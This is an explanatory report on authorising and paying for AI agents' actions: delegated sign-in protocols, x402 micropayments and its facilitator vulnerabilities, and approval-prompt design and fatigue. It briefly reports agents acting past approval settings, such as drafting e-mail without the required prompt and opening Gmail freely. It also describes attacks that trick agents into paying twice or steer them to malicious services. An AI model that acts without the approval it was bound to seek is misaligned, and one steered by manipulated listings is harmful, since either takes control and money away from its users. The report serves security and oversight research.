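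A site announces these choices in a file at `/.well-known/poppy.json`. Unlike the agent-permissions.json manifest, which lists what agents may do to each part of a page, this file mainly tells an agent where to ask. An extract for the booking site, in the format of version 1.0, might read:

```json
{
  "protocol_version": "1.0",
  "organization": {"name": "Booking Site", "domain": "booking-site.example"},
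  "auth": {
    "scopes": {
      "bookings:read": "See your bookings",
      "bookings:write": "Make, change and cancel bookings"
    },
    "scope_hints": {
      "bookings:read": {"changes": "none", "personal_data": true},
      "bookings:write": {"changes": "irreversible", "personal_data": true}
    }
  }
}
```

The protocol is for agents that work for one user at a time, as the company's agent does when it books for an employee. The booking would go as follows:

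1. The agent fetches `poppy.json` and the description file of the site's authorization server. It checks that each file refers to the other, so that a fake shop cannot borrow a real company's sign-in page.
2. The agent starts a session as a guest. It receives a short-lived session token and searches for rooms without revealing who the employee is.
3. To make the booking, it needs the employee's account. The employee signs in on the site's own page and chooses what the agent may do.
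4. The same session continues with the new access, and the agent requests the €385 room.
5. If the site requires approval for bookings, the employee approves this one.
6. The agent keeps its access to the account until the employee or the site revokes it.

*Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software from the company Datalayer that implements the October draft. The session token is tied to a key, and the agent must produce a new proof that it holds the key for each request, including retries. Connections through MCP instead use an ordinary token that works only at one server's address. The agent also gives each site a different identifier for the user, so two sites cannot compare identifiers to discover that they share a customer.

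Signing in partway through a session also has a commercial purpose. The site can link the agent's guest search to its later booking, even if one went through an API and the other through a web page. This gives the site's operator a reason to support agents, because the operator recovers some of the information about customers' behaviour that it loses when a program visits on their behalf.

The same session can cover web browsing, which ordinary OAuth does not. An agent that takes over a signed-in browser normally has all the user's access. Under the Personal Agent Protocol, the agent's browser proves which session it belongs to, and the site gives it a cookie (a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each request). The site can then apply the employee's choices on every page. If the employee allowed the agent only to view bookings, the "Cancel" button should not work. This protection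 requires the site to check the session behind every button, which takes considerable work on a large, old website.

A site may also let the agent sign in with the details users normally enter, such as an e-mail address and password. Charles calls this Mediated Sign-In, and Datalayer's software keeps the password away from the language model. This is better than pasting the password into a chat, because the site can recognize agents that sign in this way and limit them to viewing. But the employee is again giving a password to outside software, a habit OAuth was meant to end. A booking site has little reason to allow Mediated Sign-In if its own sign-in page works.

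### Version 1.0 and the files on real sites

In the October draft, users could choose only between letting an agent view an account (`poppy:read`) and letting it make changes (`poppy:write`). poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, listed finer permissions, payments and push notifications as missing on 11 October. Version 1.0, announced on 13 November, adds finer permissions by letting each company define its own scopes, explain them in plain words and mark those that allow irreversible changes, as in the extract above.

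According to Park (2026), in *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, a detailed Korean account of the release, three features remained on the roadmap in mid-November:

- **Push notifications**, which would let a site tell the agent that something had changed, such as a cancelled booking.
- **Signed approvals**, which would give the site proof that the user had agreed to a particular action.
- **Payment tied to an approval**, so that the money could pay only for what the user had approved.

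Without signed approvals, the reliability of the step "with the user's approval" depends on how each site confirms it. The booking site has good evidence if it shows the employee its own confirmation page. If it instead accepts the agent's report that the employee agreed, it has to trust the agent, as does a site that relies on the human-approval flag in a manifest.

According to Sierra's *Bret Taylor*, a company page that carries recent announcements, version 1.0 is switched on for everyone who uses Muse, Meta's personal agent, and for every merchant on Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses. On 17 November Park looked at the files of three Shopify shops and of Mercury, a banking company. All four still used version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent that supported only 1.0 could not have used any of them. The sample is small, but Shopify generates its merchants'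 files automatically, so its other shops were probably also using 0.4 that day.

The mismatch may be temporary. Lane (2026), in *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*, counts four drafts in a month, and few companies could have kept up. For now, an agent's developer has to support both versions.

The companies already using the protocol are at different stages. Turkish Airlines is closest to the hotel example. An agent can look up fares and flight status, and retrieve a booking with its reference number and the passenger's surname. Members of the airline's loyalty scheme can have the agent look for an upgrade, which they must approve before payment. Completing a purchase inside the conversation with the agent is still in development. Mercury lets agents request transfers, which go out only after passing the account's usual approval rules. Sierra also lists Synchrony, a consumer finance company,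 but Park notes that its entry describes an idea under exploration, not a working service.

More than 100 companies had joined the Personal Agent Protocol as design partners by the release of version 1.0. Many of them back several protocols, so a company's support in principle is a weak guide to what its site will accept. Dina (2026) points out in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* that Stripe and Shopify also support a rival protocol from Visa. Three days after that report, Visa became a design partner of the Personal Agent Protocol. The tracker found no mention of Anthropic, Google or Amazon among the partners on 11 October.

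### Narrowing permission to a single booking

Even with names chosen by the company, a scope like `bookings:write` covers a €900 suite as readily as a €385 double. *PACT* (2026), an Internet-Draft from April, offers one way to be more exact. The service defines "capabilities", which are named actions such as booking a room, and decides how strong an approval each one requires. A grant then gives one agent session one capability, with limits on the values the agent may enter. For the hotel stay, the limits could be:

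- Nights equal to 2.
- Refundable equal to true.
- Total price at most €400.
- One use only, expiring at midnight.

Here the service enforces all of the employee's conditions, including the refund condition that AP2 has no standard way to express. The method works only if the site's booking action has a field for each condition. It could not enforce "near the office" at a site whose booking form contains only a room code. The site would also see the employee's limits and learn that the company is willing to pay €400.

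PACT also lets a user attach a lasting grant to the installed software, so that each new session begins with it. The employee then doesn't have to approve the same limits for every trip, but the permission also remains between trips.

A site can instead hold the agent's order as a draft until somebody approves it. Operations, an extension to the Personal Agent Protocol that Datalayer's software supports, works this way. The booking site would prepare the booking as a numbered revision, with the room, dates, price and terms. The employee approves that exact revision, the agent confirms it, and the site carries it out at most once, which prevents the duplicate booking that a broken MCP connection could cause. If the price rises to €398 before the employee answers, the site can issue a new revision that needs its own approval. OpenPort, a research design from 2026, also holds an agent's write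 as a draft.

Charles reports that Datalayer tested four combinations of agent and company software, written in Python and TypeScript, and that each passed all 91 test cases for the October draft. Before these tests, Datalayer had made security fixes in response to an independent review, including a limit on the number of attempts at Mediated Sign-In. The tests show that the programs follow the draft and work with each other, but they did not involve employees, so they cannot show whether someone looking at a draft booking would notice the words "non-refundable".

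More simply, the site can give agents fewer rights than the people they act for. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* takes this approach. The booking site could let any signed-in agent search and book but reserve some actions for the employee, such as changing the account's e-mail address or adding a card. This would cause the employee almost no inconvenience, because these actions are rarely needed and can be done by hand. An attacker who controlled the agent could not use the most direct ways to take over the account.

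### Absent users and leftover access

The designs differ in what they reveal to the booking site and what they let it decide:

| | MCP | AAuth | Personal Agent Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the site recognises the agent | An identifier for the software | A key that belongs to one running agent | The agent's published description and keys |
| What the site learns about the user | The account the user signs in to | Nothing, an account, or details from the person server, depending on the mode | Nothing in a guest session, then the account |
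| What the site learns about the task | The tools the agent calls and the values it enters | The agent's requests and any mission's hash | The agent's requests and anything it says to the site's own agent |
| What the site decides | Which scopes each action requires | Whether the agent's identity is enough, or who else must agree | Which agents to admit, how users sign in and what agents may then do |

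All of these methods work best when the employee can approve a request right away by phone. If the employee is on a plane when the booking site requires `bookings:write`, an MCP agent has to wait or give up. An agent that uses the company's own account has no user to send to a sign-in page, and the MCP specification lets it abandon the request immediately. Waiting matters more for a hotel room than for a file, because another guest can take the room. Neither a 403 error nor a 202 reply reserves the room, so a site that wants these bookings should hold it for a few minutes while waiting for approval.

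AAuth has the most developed way of handling this delay. The person server can reach the employee by e-mail or push notification, an administrator can authorise the company's agents beforehand, and the server can use a mission to decide by itself. Under the Personal Agent Protocol, the employee can sign in before the flight and let the agent make bookings. In Datalayer's software, the employee can also approve a standing permission with a limit on each term, such as any refundable double room for at most €400 this week. Each of these reduces the delay by letting part of the decision be made before the agent finds a room.

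The drawback is that access lasts longer than the task. Once the hotel is booked, the agent has no further use for the employee's account, but under the Personal Agent Protocol its access continues until somebody withdraws it. An MCP client can also keep its access if the authorization server issued a refresh token. AAuth relies more on expiry. If an auth token lasts an hour, the person server, the service and the agent provider each get a chance every hour to refuse a new one. That helps only if somebody's software detects that the task is over, which is easier when the employee has closed a mission than when the agent has stopped sending requests.

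Shorter-lived tokens and narrower scopes would reduce the access an agent keeps after finishing its task, but the employee would have to sign in more often, and people who see too many sign-in pages stop reading them. The company can avoid some of this trade-off by having its software revoke the agent's token at the site when the booking confirmation arrives. The employee will have to sign in again if the agent later needs to change the booking, but that is a smaller problem than leaving an unused token that can still cancel every trip in the account.

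## Payment demanded at the moment of a request

A service can also grant access in exchange for payment. Before booking a room, the company's agent has to find out which hotels have one available, and a business that sells live room data might charge €0.01 per availability check. Opening an account and signing a contract would cost both sides far more than the check. With payment on request, the server responds to the agent's first request with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a payment attached.

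The price quote comes with HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", which web standards reserved long ago but hardly anyone used. *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (2025) describes one of the earliest schemes to use it, L402, which combines Macaroon tokens with the Bitcoin Lightning Network. The most widely used scheme today is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It has since gained support outside the crypto industry, and the 40 founding members of the x402 foundation include Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google, as Grigera Naón reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026).

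### How x402 works

Nearly all x402 payments are in USDC, a digital token that its issuer, Circle, pegs to the US dollar. The tokens move on a blockchain, which is a shared public ledger. Most sellers leave the blockchain work to a "facilitator", a company that checks each payment and submits it to the ledger. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, set out the exchange, which for an availability check would run like this:

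1. The agent asks the room-data service whether a hotel has a double room free for two nights.
2. The server replies with a 402 code and its terms: the price, the token, the blockchain and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet software signs an authorisation for that amount, and the agent repeats its request with the authorisation in a header.
4. The server sends the authorisation to the facilitator, which checks it against the terms. No money has moved yet.
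5. The server looks up the room.
6. The server asks the facilitator to settle the payment. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee, called gas.
7. Once the payment is confirmed, the server sends the agent its answer.

On Base, one of the two main blockchains for x402, the authorisation contains these fields:

```json
{
  "from": "<the company's wallet>",
  "to": "<the room-data service's wallet>",
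  "value": 10000,
  "validAfter": 1796464800,
  "validBefore": 1796464860,
  "nonce": "<a value used only once>"
}
```

USDC has six decimal places, so a value of 10,000 is one cent. (The example treats a dollar cent and a euro cent as equal.) The authorisation is valid for the 60 seconds between the two times. Because the wallet signs all these fields, the facilitator cannot take more than a cent or send it elsewhere. But no field describes what the payment is for.

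Card payments have two similar stages, but the first places a hold on the buyer's money. Verification in x402 places no hold, so a payment can pass in step 4 and fail in step 6 if the buyer spends the wallet's balance in between.

According to Coinbase's *How it works*, sellers can charge a fixed price, have the buyer authorise a maximum and then charge only for what the request used, or settle payments later in a batch. Circle batches payments because settling each one separately would make prices below a cent uneconomic.

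### Pay per crawl and the Machine Payments Protocol

In July 2025, Cloudflare announced a private test of pay per crawl, which uses the same status code but requires the agent's operator to identify itself first. Cloudflare's *Crawl pages* tells operators to set up a Cloudflare account, sign their requests with Web Bot Auth and connect to Stripe. A crawler that requests a paid page gets a 402 reply with the price in a header. It can accept that price or state a maximum price in its request. Cloudflare's *Error codes* lists a separate error for requests without a valid signature.

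According to Cloudflare's *What is Pay Per Crawl?*, the site's owner sets the price, and Cloudflare is the "merchant of record", the business that formally makes the sale. Despite its name, Pay Per Crawl may affect agents that read a page for one user. PPC Land's *Cloudflare launches pay per crawl to monetize AI content access* includes Claude-User and Perplexity-User in its list of bots.

Cloudflare's newer Monetization Gateway uses x402 instead. According to Lohe's *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (2026), it can charge for any web page, dataset, API or MCP tool behind Cloudflare's network. The gateway entered a closed test for US buyers and sellers on 30 September, and its first sellers include the financial site Stocktwits, according to Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026). *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026) describes a related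 product, Pay Per Use, which pays publishers for the uses that AI companies report. Publishers therefore depend on those companies to report honestly.

Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain company, published the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026 and submitted it to the IETF as an individual draft. API Evangelist's *Machine Payments Protocol (MPP)* describes an exchange much like that of x402, in which the server sends a "challenge", the agent returns a payment "credential", and the server provides the resource with a receipt. The main difference is that MPP was designed for several payment methods, including cards, stablecoins such as USDC, and Lightning, with a separate specification for each.

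| | x402 | Pay per crawl | MPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who identifies the agent | Nobody has to. The service sees a wallet address. | Cloudflare, from the agent's signature | Nobody has to open an account for it. What the service learns depends on the payment method. |
| Who sets the price | The service | The site's owner, through Cloudflare | The service |
| Who settles the payment | Usually a facilitator, on a blockchain | Cloudflare, as merchant of record | The provider of the chosen payment method |

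### The cost of a loop

In all three schemes the seller sets the price, and software can accept it without asking anyone. Hodge (2026) points out in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain company TRM Labs, that an x402 payment has no stage at which a person could review it. The company using the agent therefore has to decide beforehand how much the agent may spend on access. The €400 limit on the hotel booking doesn't cover access charges because it applies to the room.

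Suppose the agent checks four room types at each of 250 hotels. At €0.01 per check, the 1,000 checks cost €10. No room is cheap enough, so the agent starts again an hour later and keeps doing so:

- One run: 1,000 × €0.01 = €10.
- One day of hourly runs: 24 × €10 = €240.
- Forty hours: 40 × €10 = €400, as much as the company would pay for the room.

No single payment in this loop looks suspicious. The service may not notice anything wrong either, because it receives 24,000 paid orders.

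The company could set a cap per call, per task or per day. The table shows what the loop would cost in its first 24 hours under each cap, at the original price and at €0.50 if the service raised its price before the first run.

| Cap in the wallet | Cost at €0.01 per check | Cost at €0.50 per check |
|---|---|---|
| None | €240 | €12,000 |
| €0.02 per call | €240 | €0 |
| €5 per task, if each hourly run counts as a new task | €120 | €120 |
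| €5 per task, if all the runs count as one task | €5 | €5 |
| €20 per day | €20 | €20 |

The cap per call protects the company from a price rise but doesn't limit the number of calls. The cap per task stops the loop after 500 checks, provided that the software counts the later runs as part of the same task. If the agent can start a new task by itself, it can get another €5 to spend. The daily cap works however the software counts tasks, but the loop can use up the full €20 today, leaving nothing for any of the company's other agents that share the wallet, and spend another €20 tomorrow. It makes sense for a company to use all three caps, with the task cap at €10 or more if it wants the first search to finish.

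The maximum price in a pay-per-crawl request and the authorised maximum in x402 each limit only a single request, so the wallet has to track total spending. A prepaid balance also caps total spending, unless it refills automatically.

Testing these caps may cost real money. *x402 Leads the Market for Agents* (2026) catalogued 124 x402 providers and found that almost none let an agent simulate a payment.

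### What the payment leaves open

Payment can replace the setup that services normally require before granting access. Polygon's *How it works* describes x402 as needing "no signup, API key, or contract", which for a one-cent check is an improvement on OAuth's sign-in pages and registrations. Payment can also replace identity, because the service needs only a valid signature from a wallet with enough money in it. According to *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026), Cloudflare makes identity optional for the agent wallets it announced in August.

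Paying per request doesn't make the agent anonymous. A wallet's payments are visible on the public blockchain, so anyone who learns that the wallet belongs to the company can see which services it pays. *Hardening x402* (2026) adds that the payment carries the resource's address and description, and sometimes the agent's reason for buying. The seller and the facilitator both receive these details, and the protocol doesn't require either to delete them. A reason such as "hotel near the client's office" could reveal a confidential meeting.

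The agent also has no assurance about what it is buying. The room-data service could return last week's availability, and the agent would discover this only when it tried to book. By then it could not reclaim the money, because a settled x402 payment is effectively irreversible and has no equivalent of a card chargeback. The seller can choose to return the money as a new payment. Developers have built add-ons for refunds and for escrow, in which a third party holds the money until delivery. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, a security analysis from May 2026, cites x402r for refunds and PayCrow for escrow.

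Losing a cent this way hardly matters, but some sellers now accept the same kind of payment for whole hotel stays. Crypto News Navigator's *Agentic payments surge to the highest level in 3 months* reports that Travala, a travel company, launched a service in June that lets agents search for, reserve and pay for rooms in USDC at 2.2 million properties. If the company's agent paid €385 for a refundable room like this, the refund would depend on the seller honouring its terms. (The buyer's legal rights are a separate matter.)

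A valid payment, like a signed request, does not show that the company wanted the purchase. An AP2 mandate could record what the user allowed, but a seller that charges one cent per answer has little reason to ask for a mandate.

### Flaws in checking and settling payments

Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators that together handled 99% of the x402 transactions the team observed. They wrote eight security rules (for example, a payment must match the seller's terms and work only once) and sent each facilitator altered payments to see which it accepted. Every facilitator broke at least one rule. The 31 vulnerabilities they counted include cases they classed as high risk without completing the attack, partly to avoid harming real sellers.

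The most common problems arise from the gap between verification and settlement. In one attack that the team confirmed, a buyer sends the same signed payment with many requests at once. Verification does not mark the payment as used, so the facilitator approves each request, and the seller may hand over its data many times for one payment. The team found 12 facilitators exposed to some form of this "free shopping" and confirmed it end to end at two. A seller can protect itself by releasing nothing until settlement succeeds, but before version 0.2.1, Coinbase's software for one popular web framework released the data right after verification.

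Most of these flaws cost the seller or the facilitator money. The buyer's main risk is paying and getting nothing. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) demonstrates on a test network one way this can happen. If somebody else settles the signed payment first, the server responds with another 402. An agent that treats every 402 as a request for money might then pay again, which is another reason for a spending cap per task. The same paper warns that attackers can manipulate the directories agents use to find paid services and steer agents to malicious ones.

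Wang and colleagues reported their findings to 14 of the 15 operators in January 2026. By early February, Coinbase and two others had confirmed six vulnerabilities and fixed some of them, so the results describe the facilitators before those fixes.

### Real purchases and artificial traffic

The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% were for less than ten cents. Grigera Naón reports these figures as evidence of a boom and does not mention any screening for artificial traffic.

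Such screening changes the picture a great deal. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. They traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went afterwards, and sorted the payments into three groups:

| What the money did | Share of payments | Share of value |
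|---|---|---|
| Returned to the same wallet or stayed in a closed loop | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Moved within a group of linked wallets | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Reached a wallet outside any group they could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025, then all stopped within the same two seconds. Ling and colleagues explain that there was an incentive to make such payments because public rankings list services by number of payments, some crypto tokens are traded on the basis of that number, and facilitators were paying the gas fees. They estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost only about $356,000 in gas. The largest sustained fall in traffic began on 1 January 2026, the day the biggest facilitator introduced a fee per payment.

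The estimate of genuine trade is a range because linked wallets, the middle group, might belong to a platform that pays on behalf of real customers. The lower bound is $187,861, the amount that services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue received from payers with no visible link to them. It excludes any seller outside that catalogue. The upper bound is $20.3 million, the amount that could not be proven artificial.

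Hodge estimated how much of the trade came from AI agents rather than ordinary scripts, which leave the same record. Across three blockchains, $52.7 million had passed through x402 since May 2025. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that looked like the work of agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million in 16 months. The test assumes that agents pay varying prices, which Hodge concedes may undercount agents with a single purpose. The company's agent would count as a script because it pays one cent for every check.

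These figures exclude pay per crawl and MPP, whose payments need not appear on a public ledger. On x402, an agent looking for room data would have few established sellers to choose from. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 offers on Base in Coinbase's catalogue, but these led to only 811 different recipients, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10.

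## Asking the user to approve an action

An x402 payment goes through without anyone reviewing it, which is tolerable for a one-cent availability check. For a €385 room, the company may want the employee to approve the payment first. The agent's software can stop before an action, describe it in an approval prompt, and wait for the employee to allow or deny it.

An agent needs a rule for when to stop and ask for approval. Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser, asks before any action it can't undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of prompt in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. One asks the user for a yes or no, and the other hands control to the user, who can change the details before the action runs.

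Commercial agents apply such rules unevenly. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five of them in May and June 2026. In chat mode, ChatGPT asked before every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no permission settings, and the agent opened Gmail freely. Claude had a setting labelled "Needs approval", which a user could reasonably have expected to produce a prompt every time. With it on, Claude still created an e-mail draft without asking, apparently because an automatic reviewer had inferred permission from the request.

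Prompts also differ in what they show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. A booking agent could make the same mistake by asking the employee to approve "submit form: booking". A better prompt would compare the request with the offer:

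| | The employee asked for | The agent wants to book |
|---|---|---|
| Nights | 2 | 2 |
| Total price | At most €400 | €338 |
| Cancellation | Refundable | Non-refundable |

This is the €338 rate that passed every check in AP2. The employee has a fair chance of noticing the last row if the software took "non-refundable" from the site's own offer rather than from the agent's summary.

### Changes between approval and payment

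Suppose the employee approves a refundable room at €385 and the agent pays twenty minutes later. By then the price may have risen to €415, or only the non-refundable rate may be left. The site may have added breakfast to the basket, or the payment form could name a different recipient. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because conditions can change between the check and the action that relies on it.

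Agents have this problem even without an approval step, because a page can change during the several seconds a model takes to decide on each click. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents on nine staged pages and five real websites that changed during those seconds. In one case, the agent was to buy a ticket if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was deciding. In others, an advertisement moved to where the agent was about to click, or a one-time password expired. All ten agents failed on at least one kind of change. Agents that identify a button through the page's code often coped when the layout moved, but that did not help them when the price changed.

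Jiang and colleagues address this by recording changes to the page while the model plans and checking that record just before the click. If something relevant has changed, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but it may interrupt the user often on a page that changes frequently. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) reports more modest results on 66 tasks that went beyond web pages. Three defences together cut the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%.

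A slow answer from the user makes the gap between checking the offer and paying for it much longer, so the agent should fetch the offer again after the approval and compare the hotel, dates, total, terms and recipient. If any of them has become worse, it should ask again. The offer can still change between this last comparison and the charge. The site or the wallet can close that gap by accepting an approval only for one exact offer, as AP2 does with the hash of a signed checkout.

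### Whether people read the prompts

None of this helps if the employee clicks "allow" without reading. This habit is commonly called approval fatigue, and most of the evidence on it comes from programmers, who have used agents with approval prompts heavily.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These are self-reports, so they probably overstate how careful people are.

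Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown a clearly dangerous command in one prompt partway through a session, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

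Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it was about to replace the prompts with an automatic check. The testers also had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, so 13.6% may well be too low for people protecting something they care about. The figure would have to be many times higher before prompts looked like a strong defence.

As users gain experience, they move from approving actions beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in. According to Blockchain News, which summarises another Anthropic study, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. This works for code, which a programmer can often restore, but less well for a non-refundable room, because the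 employee who interrupts after the payment has lost the money.

Reading carefully is not always enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another, a participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, much like the table above. Twelve new participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes similar overconfidence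 among 36 people who checked an agent's programming work. The side-by-side prompt is therefore a sensible design, but users may still miss the €338 rate.

### A month of prompts

A rough calculation shows how much attention matters. Suppose an employee gets 50 prompts a day from various agents, or 1,000 in a month of 20 working days, and 1 in 100 is harmful. If careful reading catches 90% of harmful requests and a quick click catches none, the employee approves 10 × (1 − 0.9 × the share of prompts read carefully) of the month's 10 harmful requests.

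| Share of prompts read carefully | Harmful requests approved in a month |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 5.5 |
| 15% | 8.7 |
| 5% | 9.6 |

The second row is close to how Salerno and colleagues' respondents say they behave. The third row corresponds to a catch rate of 13.5%, almost exactly that of Anthropic's testers. The one-in-100 figure is invented, and doubling it would double every number in the right-hand column.

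Suppose software decides 900 of the requests itself and asks about the other 100, or five a day, and the employee reads 80% of those carefully. If all 10 harmful requests are among the 100, then 2.8 get through on average. If the software wrongly allows three without asking, the employee sees only seven, and about 5 get through, which is hardly better than when the employee reads half of all 1,000 prompts. Reducing the number of prompts therefore helps only if the software is good at choosing which requests to ask about.

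### What happened with phone permissions

Phone makers faced a similar problem earlier. Until 2015, Android showed users an app's whole list of permissions at installation, and they had to accept all of them or do without the app. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and only 3% of people in an online survey could correctly answer three questions about what the permissions meant.

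Android then began asking when an app first needed something, such as the camera, and let users refuse that one thing. Weicheng Cao and colleagues followed 1,719 people in 2021 and found that users were more than twice as likely to deny a request they had not expected. That suggests people used the context which a list at installation could not give them. (The two studies measured different things, so they don't show how much better the decisions became.)

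The benefit of asking late carries over from phones to agents, but much else does not. A phone has a short, fixed list of permissions, and "camera" means the same thing in every app. An agent chooses its actions as it goes, so the user has to judge both what an action will do and whether it belongs to the task, as Salerno and colleagues point out. Phone users can also turn off camera access later, whereas a payment may be final. Phone permission prompts usually appear while the owner is using the app, but an agent's prompt may arrive when the user is busy with something else, such as a meeting.

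### Each action, the plan or only the exceptions

The software could ask about every action, ask once about a plan, or ask only when something is out of the ordinary.

Asking about every action gives the employee the most chances to object, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that it also gives them the least reason to read each request. Asking only at the end is not much better for long tasks. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed that people who find an error at the end trace it back to the step where it happened, correct it and have the agent redo everything after it. Their model places checkpoints to minimise the expected total time, including interruptions and rework. In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred these checkpoints to a single confirmation at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. However, the model considers only time, and a mistake that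 costs €338 calls for different treatment from one that takes ten minutes to fix.

People seem to engage with plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though users surely reject some plans to make ordinary revisions and not because they spotted a safety problem. The employee also approves a plan before the agent has found a room, so even a good plan, such as "Search three sites, pick the cheapest refundable double and pay", doesn't include the hotel, price or cancellation date.

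The third option, asking only about exceptions, depends on who defines an exception. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three arrangements in a study of 113 people who do not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request, such as adding $12 travel insurance or buying a $25 lounge pass.

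| | Approve every action | A model selects what to ask about | The user sets standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The standing rules did worst. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. So they still made most decisions at the prompt, where they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. For the lounge pass, 61.3% of those prompted said yes, compared with 32.4% of those asked to approve every action. Part of that gap is a selection effect, because anyone who had chosen "never" for spending did not get the prompt. But selection can't explain the lower overall blocking rate, which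 also counts automatic refusals.

Yan's measure is strict because it includes unrequested actions that many people would welcome, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group allowed. No real money was at stake. Still, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to a person for approval, and people approved 46.1% of them, which suggests that better selection of the actions to send may not be enough.

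### Shoppers who want the final click

Consumers nevertheless want to be asked, and they say so in survey after survey.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture, January 2026 | 25,590 consumers in 16 countries | 74% would let an agent handle routine tasks, 32% would hand over purchase decisions, and 9% are open to fully autonomous shopping |
| ACI Worldwide, 2026 | US and UK consumers who buy fashion | 7% would allow purchases without approval under conditions set beforehand |
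| Radial, undated | Consumers in two surveys | 53% would require approval before any purchase |

The first row comes from Accenture's *Consumer Pulse Research 2026* (2026). Sataua's *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (2026) reports the second, and Chain Store Age's *Consumer use of Agentic AI shopping assistants lags interest* reports the third. All three companies sell services to retailers or banks. Their questions differ, so the percentages are not comparable, but the direction is consistent and matches academic work. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked 289 US adults about 45 everyday and work tasks, and many were happy for an agent to do much of the work as long as they kept oversight or the final say.

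Products follow this preference. Meta's Muse presents a purchase for final approval, and Mastercard's new virtual card for agents lets the cardholder either require approval before checkout or set limits and skip approval.

Hotels may be a partial exception. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) had 15 people judge 270 shopping situations and choose the most they would let an agent do alone. Participants allowed an automatic purchase in 50% of judgements about hotels and 25% of those about fashion, but they disagreed widely. Even when the product suited the buyer, the price was normal and returns were allowed, they refused an automatic purchase in most judgements (37 of 63).

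### Fewer prompts, and the limits of automatic checks

There is a strong case for asking less often, because people stop reading frequent prompts and most prompts concern actions that nobody would refuse. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the check to the impact of the action, with logging for ordinary navigation and a preview or explicit approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The company's agent could then search without asking and request approval once, before it pays. Under South's proposal to send only unusual requests to a person, the agent could skip even that prompt for a routine room and ask the employee only about the small hotel that wants a deposit.

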